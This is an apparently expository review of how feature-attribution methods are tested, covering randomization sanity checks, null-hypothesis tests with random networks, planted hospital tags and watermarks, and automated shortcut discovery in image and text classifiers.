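| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
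| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | signs change, the object's outline stays | signs change, the outline stays |
| Guided Backprop | map stays almost the same | map changes somewhat but still covers most of the digit |

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. If the sign of the scores was ignored, as it is in many heatmaps, the correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the heatmap after several more steps of randomization.

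The digit's outline remains visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Black background pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

Gradients can also trace outlines without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues show this for an untrained network with a single convolutional layer, and a row of eight pixels with brightness 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 illustrates why. Each unit takes two neighbouring pixels, computes 3 × (right pixel) − 2 × (left pixel), and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's output is the sum of all units. Each unit outputs 4 in the bright half and 1 in the dark half. The unit that straddles the edge computes 3 − 8 = −5, so it outputs zero.

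A pixel away from the edge and the ends of the row feeds into two active units, so its gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The unit between the last bright pixel and the first dark pixel is inactive, so those pixels have gradients of 3 and −2, respectively. The map is flat except at the edge, even though the weights are arbitrary and the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compare the methods that fail their tests to edge detectors, which process an image without a model.

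### What a pass or a fail means

Passing these tests is necessary, because a method whose maps never respond to the labels or the weights can't reveal what a network has learned. But it isn't sufficient, because the tests only require the map to change, and it can change in a useless way. Random noise generated using the weights as a seed would pass easily, and so would GradCAM with its ranking reversed. The model contrast score is stricter on this point, because it requires the object's attribution to be higher in the network that needs the object.

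Some methods are almost certain to pass because of how they work. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) tested methods such as SHAP, which hide features and record how the output changes, on one tabular and three image datasets. The methods reliably passed the random-weights test, as expected, because they use only the model's outputs, which random weights scramble. Passing also doesn't show that a method handles suppressors correctly. The gradient passes both tests but still gives x₂ in the two-feature example a score of −0.59.

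An attribution method that fails the random-weights test may not be a bad one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network has to respond to it, and an untrained network may also respond to it because of its architecture. A perfectly good method would then give similar maps for both networks and fail. The same might happen with ImageNet photographs, which usually show a single, centred object.

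They express this as a causal graph in which the task influences both the trained model and the images used for testing. To remove the confounding, they average over the tasks t that an image x could have come from:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues used only natural tasks, but Yona and Greenfeld also used artificial ones. In one of these, the network has to detect whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. Guided Backprop now gives clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on complete digits.

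Another of their experiments is similar to BAM but smaller. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition, both to 99% accuracy. In their examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlight whichever item the network was trained to classify. They also tested pairs of photographs placed side by side, where only one photograph determined the label. Both methods highlighted that photograph in the trained network, but highlighted the two photographs in the untrained network.

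This is hard to reconcile with Yang and Kim, who found that Guided Backprop hardly distinguishes their networks. The two studies used different networks, images and kinds of evidence. Yang and Kim averaged scores over thousands of images, while Yona and Greenfeld mostly show example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues warned against visual inspection. Yona and Greenfeld's results show that Guided Backprop can respond to the task, but not how reliably it does so.

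Yona and Greenfeld think the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because the plain gradient and Guided Backprop, the only two they tried, both pass once the tasks are suitable. They don't conclude that Guided Backprop is a good method. The freedom to pick tasks adds to this weakness, since a single task with different maps is enough to make the average non-zero.

Later work found that technical details also affect test results. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. For instance, when only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image as before. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that all methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights,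 but that results can depend on how one draws the weights.

The order in which layers are shuffled can matter even more. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining why a network places two images close together or far apart, and tests it on images of a bee and a fly. For the fourth layer in its results, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were shuffled from top to bottom, −0.18 when they were shuffled from bottom to top, and 0.92 when only that layer was shuffled. Reporting only the 0.92 would make the method look insensitive to the model.

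Researchers still use the test, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) resets the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and treats the result only as a complementary diagnostic.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes to turn random networks into a formal statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis detected what looked like brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain nothing relevant.

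The test needs a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits. One computes T for the trained network, then builds B random networks, applies the same method to each of them and computes T again:

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

Suppose T is the share of a map's total score that falls on the pasted object, and a trained object network reaches 0.6. If 3 of 20 random networks also reach 0.6, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the object's high share is weak evidence that training contributed to it. If none do, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest possible value with 20 random networks.

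The result depends heavily on the choice of T. For attributions, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs. But the formula evaluates each random network's explanation on that same random network. A linear model's gradient exactly matches the effects of equal small changes to each feature, whether the weights are trained or random, so T and p are both 1 every time. With this statistic, a perfectly accurate method could never produce a significant result. The test makes more sense if T measures something training should have added.

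Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies here. If random networks highlight the digit too, the trained network's map will not stand out in the test, even though it may be correct.

The paper mentions attributions but applies the test only to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's internal activations. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT. But no layer stood out when compared with 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Much of the information was already in the input words, and even random layers passed it on. Attributions could also benefit from this kind of baseline, but how much is unknown.

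Researchers can also shuffle the labels, reset a single block of the network or use a partly trained copy. Each of these tests something different. The paper calls the correction a low bar. An explanation that does better than random networks may still be one of many that fit the trained network equally well.

### Sentences with nothing to learn

With text, an experimenter can easily randomize the inputs as well as the labels. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and gave each sequence a random label, so no token or position carried any information about it. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third put a set of different punctuation marks in random order.

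Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, with ten random seeds, and both models performed at chance. They then used six attribution methods to find the most important token in each test sequence. A method with no preference would rank each of the 20 positions first equally often, and each token in proportion to how common it is. They measured the deviation from these expected frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. The table gives averages over the six methods.

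| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias. On full stops and commas, its distance was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. ModernBERT's explanations depended less on position and more on the token than BERT's, which Kamp and colleagues call a trade-off. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only two models.

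They expect these preferences to come from the attribution methods rather than the models, since the data contain nothing to learn. But chance performance only shows that the models learned no association with the label. A model can still rely on the first token and be wrong half the time, in which case the gradient would correctly highlight that token. The methods give different attributions for the same model, so they must contribute something to the preferences, but some difference is normal between methods that measure different things.

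A behavioural check could help separate the two sources. Kamp and colleagues deleted either the top token or every other token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct label. The average change was close to zero for all methods. With random labels, though, it would be close to zero even if every deletion had a large effect, because a deletion that favours one class counts as a gain for half of the sequences and a loss for the other half. The average absolute change would have been more informative.

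A follow-up used real sentences and two models, BERT and ModernBERT, that had learned to detect causal relations almost perfectly. Each input joined three causal sentences or three non-causal ones, and each triple appeared in all six orders. If position made no difference, the top token would be in the first, middle and last sentence equally often. For BERT, it was somewhat more often in the last, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even split was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with a version of SHAP, so the choice of method can matter even for an accurate model. These distances are much smaller than most of those in the artificial data, but they aren't directly comparable because there were three positions instead of 20.

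### The cost of a second label

Changing the task changes much more than the reliance on one feature. BAM's object network learns what dogs and backpacks look like, while its scene network learns about bamboo and beds, so the two may differ in everything they compute. A method that separates them might still miss a much smaller difference, such as a pneumonia detector that has begun to rely a little on the hospital tag. The graded version is closer to this case because its scene labels stay the same. Shuffled labels are further from it, since a network that memorizes its training images has to tell individual digits apart, and nobody knows in advance what its map for a new digit should look like.

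The method also needs a second label that is unrelated to the first. The hospital could serve as the second label for the pooled X-rays, but it is strongly associated with pneumonia, so a pneumonia detector and a hospital detector might both rely on the tag. Their maps would then look alike because both correctly show that reliance. An experimenter would first have to select images so that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, but then the tag would also no longer help the detector predict pneumonia.

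Yang and Kim avoided the problem by pasting objects into scenes, so BAM's images contain objects that were never part of the original scene. They say that good results on BAM don't guarantee correct attributions for real photographs. They consider BAM an easier test and expect a method that fails it to fail harder ones too.

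## Hospital tags planted in X-rays: models with and without a known shortcut

BAM's two networks perform different tasks. An experimenter can instead keep the task the same and paste a hospital tag onto one class of one model's training images, which produces two X-ray models that differ mainly in their reliance on the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models to test whether explanations of a network's predictions can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. For example, an engineer might receive a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without being told that it relies on a hospital tag.

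Their main example is bone age, which radiologists judge from an X-ray of a child's hand. The networks learned from 12,282 X-rays to distinguish five stages, from infancy to after puberty. For the altered training sets, the researchers added one of three signals to the pre-puberty X-rays: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds, and trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition.

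### Checking that the network learned the shortcut

A network may ignore a planted signal, as the dog in nine of BAM's ten scene types showed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore calculate a *spurious score* for each network f, where j is the class that carried the signal in training:

spurious score = P( f(x with the signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Suppose a network assigns 160 of 200 untagged X-rays to a stage other than pre-puberty. The experimenter pastes the tag onto these 160, and the network now classifies 144 of them as pre-puberty, for a score of 144/160, or 0.90. A network with a score above 0.85 counts as a *spurious model*. A *normal model* must score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class, so here fewer than 16 of the 160 X-rays may switch to pre-puberty. Networks in between belong to neither group.

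This is a good behavioural check because only the signal in the X-rays changes. But it only counts changes in the predicted class. A tag can shift a normal model's probabilities without changing the class, so a small attribution on the tag might be correct. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses only the tag, since it still has to use the hand to distinguish the other four stages.

### Three comparisons

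| Comparison | Map to assess | Compared with | What high similarity would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | spurious model, X-ray with tag | an ideal map that scores only the tag | the method finds the tag |
| Cause for concern | spurious model, X-ray without tag | normal model, X-ray without tag | the map gives no warning |
| False alarm | normal model, X-ray with tag | spurious model, X-ray with tag | the map can suggest reliance where there is none |

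A variant of the false-alarm comparison sets the normal model's map against the ideal map.

For attributions, the measure of similarity is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers also use to judge image compression. It moves a small window over both maps and calculates, at each position,

(2·μ₁·μ₂ + c₁)(2·σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two maps within the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The index averages this value over all windows. Identical maps score 1. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high, since two unrelated images usually score far below 0.1.

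These are the results for bone age with the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

### What a similarity of 0.65 is worth

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first row that attributions can reveal a visible signal if the user already knows about it. The last row weakens the evidence for this, because the tag hardly affects the normal models, yet their maps of the same X-rays also resemble the ideal map (0.46 to 0.61). Only the difference between the two rows can come from reliance on the tag, and it ranges from 0.09 for the gradient to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. For the dog photographs, the difference is at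 most 0.07, and the gradient's maps are slightly closer to the ideal map for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71).

One likely reason is the tag's sharp edges. The tag is also new to the normal models, which were trained on the unaltered images.

The index itself may be another reason. If both maps are black within a window, the formula gives c₁·c₂/(c₁·c₂) = 1, a perfect match. The ideal map is black everywhere except on the tag, so a method with clean, sparse maps gets a high similarity whether or not it highlights the tag. This could explain why Guided Backprop has the highest value in all four rows, including those where a high value is bad. When the signal is a blurred background, the ideal map covers a large area, and Guided Backprop drops to 0.13, the lowest of the four methods.

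The rule of thumb is also too generous. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), compared gradient maps of the same pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained to classify clothing and the other digits. The similarity between the maps was 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001. Two maps can therefore look moderately similar even when their rankings of the pixels are almost unrelated.

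The cause-for-concern row is hard to interpret. For three of the methods, the values are between 0.35 and 0.39, so by the rule of thumb the spurious and normal models' maps look quite different even without a tag. To tell whether that is a warning sign, we would need to compare two normal models with different seeds, but the paper's tables only give averages over the seeds. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't alert a user to an unknown signal. They are probably right in practice, since the engineer has no normal model for comparison.

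But a signal she doesn't know about may still appear in the images she looks at. If the tag was common in the training data, it is probably common in test images from the same hospital, and some of her heatmaps will highlight it. She still has to request the map for the class that the tag predicts, notice the tag and draw the right conclusion.

The blur is a harder case because it has no outline. All four methods scored between 0.13 and 0.21 for the known signal on bone age, although adding the blur changed more than 85% of the eligible predictions. This result calls for some caution, because a second table in the paper's appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, with no explanation for the difference.

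### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people can tell when a model relies on spurious signals. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals.

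Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from TCAV (the concept-based method from the BAM experiment), a list of the most influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
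| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any kind of explanation rated the spurious model 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, only the TCAV group rated it below the middle of the scale. The SmoothGrad group gave the same rating with and without the warning.

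The warning also lowered two of the ratings for the normal model, so it may have worked partly by making people more suspicious in general. Warned people who saw only predictions preferred the spurious model to the normal one, for no obvious reason. With 16 conditions and a five-point scale, a median can easily move by one point by chance. The ranking of the explanations is therefore less certain than the finding that no unwarned group rejected the spurious model.

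TCAV's advantage depends on someone having thought of the tag, because defining the concept requires a collection of tagged images. When Adebayo and colleagues compared bone-age models using only anatomical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test could not distinguish spurious from normal models. They also considered a variant that uses image segments as concepts, so nobody has to define them. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

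The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues had somewhat more hopeful results. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, they gave the spurious model a median rating of 2, against 4 for a normal model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants said that the spurious model's maps did not highlight what they had expected. The spurious signal was the whole background, which is harder to overlook than a small tag.

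The same participants were much quicker to reject models with other defects, such as incorrect training labels or a randomly reset top layer. But they did so mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they hardly used the maps. A model that relies on a spurious signal predicts correctly as long as the signal is present, so its predictions don't reveal the defect.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

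For the automatic tests in their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed all birds on a sky background and all dogs in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. They took this as evidence that a correct attribution map should highlight the background, and compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps.

One ideal map gave every background pixel the same score and the animal zero. The other weighted the background pixels by the method's own attributions for the empty background. All methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second version. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored highest on the second version (0.98) but almost lowest on the first (0.075). The second version mainly tests whether a method's map of the background stays the same when an animal appears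 in front of it, so a method can score well even if its map was wrong to begin with.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), found a more basic problem. They trained a network on the same data, and it was highly accurate when tested on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. Either the background or the animal was enough for a correct answer, so a map that highlights the dog might be right. They make a similar objection to BAM, where a scene network can rely on the scene alone no matter how strongly a dog predicts the label.

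The spurious score partly addresses this objection by showing that the tag can override everything else in the X-ray, but the hand may still play a role when a tagged X-ray really is pre-puberty.

### Making the signal indispensable

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose making the original image uninformative. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A network that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. The experimenter then adds a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. At r = 0.5, a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, because guessing on 200 test images reaches even 60% accuracy only about 0.3% of the time.

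A missing watermark is informative too, so their measure covers the whole region R that any version of the signal could change, and gives the region's share of all attribution:

share(R) = Σ |s_j| over the pixels in R / Σ |s_j| over all pixels

At r = 0.5 they expect this share to be close to 1. They trained 100 networks on photographs of easily confused bird species, using watermarks, blur, noise and changes in brightness or hue as signals. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently produced a share close to 1. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The methods worked better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

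An expected share of 1 is too strict for some signals. A network may need to compare part of a photograph with its surroundings to detect that the part has been brightened. The surrounding pixels then act as suppressors for the photograph's original brightness, and a method that gives them a score correctly reflects the model. A watermark is a fairer test because it is recognizable by its shape.

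With r above 0.5, a network can divide its reliance between the watermark and the bird. Zhou and colleagues derive a lower bound on the watermark's Shapley value for a perfect classifier. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most r with the original photograph alone, and 1 whenever the watermark is visible. The watermark therefore adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and at least 1 − r when it is revealed second. The average of these two gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is at least 1.5 − r, so at r = 0.8 the watermark should get at least 70% of the attribution. SHAP's share for the watermark did fall as r rose, but for the other signals most methods' attributions hardly changed with r.

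They advise developers to test an attribution method before using it on the real model, by training another model that is guaranteed to use a certain feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. This is sensible, but a developer can only do it for shortcuts she has thought of. She most needs heatmaps for less visible signals, which no method reliably found.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody planted

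*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) presents a four-stage system that searches for unknown shortcuts in text classifiers without using attributions.

1. Propose. A large language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Filter. The system runs the patterns on 5,000 training examples and merges near-duplicates. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label and tests the association again on held-out examples.
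3. Verify. The system first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern counts as verified if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
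4. Correct. The system uses the patterns to form balanced groups of examples and retrains all or part of the classifier on them.

The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten survived the filter. Of these, the edits verified nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar language model with more extensive pretraining. Here are five of the ten:

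| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
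| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, but the last row, which they take as evidence, hardly supports this. Its drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drop in the row above, which passed. The pattern failed because there were only 27 edited pairs, and the paper estimates that a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

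The retraining separately tests whether BERT relied on shared words. If it did, reducing that reliance should raise its accuracy on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading. The best correction method raised it from 52% to 65%. On online comments labelled for toxicity, a correction raised BERT's accuracy for the worst-off group from 59% to 72%. Earlier work had reached 70% using hand-labelled groups.

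Having a language model propose patterns also helped with the toxicity data. A simple search for the words most associated with toxicity returned only insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for six of the eight identity groups (such as religious and ethnic groups) that the dataset's creators had labelled. The edits verified all ten patterns for both classifiers.

One of the ten, however, is the presence of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it had the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT. An insult is real evidence of toxicity, so here the model relies on a feature that is substantively related to the target. The system cannot reliably separate such features from spurious ones, so a person still has to decide.

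In film reviews, UNMASK found many words associated with positive or negative sentiment, but none of the 13 patterns it could test passed verification. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because words like "excellent" express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. But the same argument applies to insults, which passed verification. The film-review patterns more likely failed because each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so the remaining or replacement words supported the same prediction. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores "excellent".

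The verification also depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer found that, of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But a rewritten sentence usually differs in other ways too, and when several patterns occur together, the system tries to remove them all at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

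It is also quite possible that GPT-4o learned about these shortcuts from papers, because researchers have written about shared words and negation in MNLI since at least 2018. RewardBench 2, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, is a better test of discovery because it dates from 2025 and is newer than GPT-4o. In one part of it, UNMASK found that answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected. But there was no classifier to test, so the result shows only a statistical association.

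Finally, the system can only find patterns that can be written as a line of code, such as shared words or sentence length, which rules out topic and style. A hospital tag would also be difficult to find, because an X-ray consists of thousands of brightness values, and no simple rule about them identifies a tag that can vary in position, size and shape.

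## Watermarks on cats and dogs: changing what the training data make informative

The best-known shortcut found with a heatmap is also a small tag in the corner of an image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarizes the edges in many small patches of an image and feeds the summary into a linear model. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They recognized horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80% and 82%.

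Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back one layer at a time, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. On a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The same research group had already compared the two kinds of classifier on this dataset in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015).

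Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from the images. The Fisher vector classifier no longer predicted "horse", while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

They called this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concluded that explanations help to detect such strategies. Four-fifths of the horse images had no tag, and for many of those the classifier relied on the hurdles at riding events, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) overstates the case when it says that the tags let the classifier identify horses "almost perfectly".

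The edits show that the classifier relied on the tag, but the heatmap may have highlighted the tag only because its letters are bright and have sharp edges. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested this by training networks for which a watermark was useful, useless or absent from the training data.

### Three training sets

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark near the top, a translucent white logo with lettering. In the *balanced* version, half of each class has it. The third has no watermarks. For each version, they trained a small convolutional network on five random splits of the data, with five random seeds per split.

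To check the networks' behaviour, they tested each one on all three kinds of data. The AUROC (called AUC earlier) is the probability that the network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

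The confounded networks clearly learned the shortcut. On data confounded in the same way as their training data, the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80. On balanced data the watermark is uninformative but still pushes half of the cats towards "dog", and the AUROC drops to 0.79. The drop is smaller on images without watermarks, because the missing watermark affects every image in much the same way and hardly changes their ranking. The remaining gap between 0.86 and 0.90 suggests that these networks also learned a little less about the animals.

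### Four explanations for a highlighted watermark

Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed attributions for both. They measured the *relative importance on the watermark* (RIW):

RIW = average absolute score of the watermark's pixels / average absolute score of all pixels

For images without the watermark, the numerator uses the pixels where the watermark would have been. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 1 means that those pixels get 12% of the total importance, and an RIW of 2 means they get 24%. If a method gave all the importance to the watermark, the RIW would be about 8.3.

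They considered four explanations for a high RIW:

| Explanation | What scores respond to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | features that carry information about the class | RIW is much higher for confounded networks than for the others |
| Suppression | features that help the network remove noise | RIW is much higher for balanced networks than for those trained without watermarks, and perhaps a little higher still for confounded ones |
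| Novelty | features that were absent from the training data | RIW is high only when a network trained without watermarks sees one |
| Salience | bright or sharp-edged parts of the test image | RIW is higher whenever a watermark is present, and training hardly matters |

They also allowed for a mixture of these, or none. In their view, attributions would be useful for quality control only if they reflected informativeness. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defended this standard in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*. It is stricter than asking whether a score reflects the model's reliance on a feature, and the difference affects how to interpret the results.

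As mentioned earlier, informativeness also predicts that a confounded network's RIW stays high when the watermark is missing from its usual place.

### The watermark stands out in every setting

The experiment compared five attribution methods. Two were Integrated Gradients, discussed in earlier sections, and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients. Another two were versions of LRP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The fifth, Deconvolution, works backwards through the network like a gradient but passes on only positive values. For comparison, Clark and colleagues also calculated the RIW of two maps that don't involve a network: the image's brightness and the output of a Laplace filter, which highlights edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours.

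The table gives the RIW with and without a watermark in the test image, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 / 1.11 | 1.68 / 1.04 | 2.38 / 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 / 1.11 | 1.67 / 1.04 | 2.32 / 1.18 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 / 1.16 | 1.71 / 1.07 | 2.25 / 1.20 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 / 1.01 | 1.70 / 0.98 | 3.03 / 1.14 |
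| Deconvolution | 1.37 / 1.05 | 1.29 / 1.05 | 1.77 / 1.24 |
| Laplace filter | 1.69 / 1.06 | same | same |
| Image brightness | 1.40 / 0.98 | same | same |

The RIW is roughly 2 for most methods with a watermark and close to 1 without one, whatever the network learned. A filter that uses no information about the network or the animals gives almost the same value as the balanced networks' attributions. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied. They also agree with an earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), in which popular attribution methods often did no better than edge detectors at finding the features that mattered.

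Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor accounts for:

| Factor | Share of the variation, depending on the method |
|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test image | 45–67% |
| All three training settings | 8–31% |
| Balanced training or training without watermarks | 10–33% |
| Confounded training or training without watermarks | 3–26% |
| Confounded or balanced training | 2–3% |

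The last row is the most direct test of informativeness, and the effect is tiny. The prediction about missing watermarks fails too, since the confounded networks' RIW is only slightly above 1 on images without a watermark. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can detect watermarks with units that are active only when a watermark is present. In an image without one, small changes to a pixel don't activate these units, so a gradient of zero through them is correct even though the network's output depends on their being inactive.

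Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main driver of the scores and that the attributions are "largely independent of the actual model". The first claim is better supported than the second. Training without watermarks raised the RIW considerably for every method, so the scores do depend on the network, though mostly not in the way that someone looking for shortcuts would want. Clark and colleagues also concede that informativeness and novelty may still affect the scores.

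### How small is the difference?

The 2 to 3% comes from pooling images with and without watermarks. The networks barely differ on images without a watermark, and the increase in RIW when a watermark is present is much larger than any other difference. The difference between confounded and balanced training therefore accounts for only a small share of the total, even though it is quite visible on the watermarked images.

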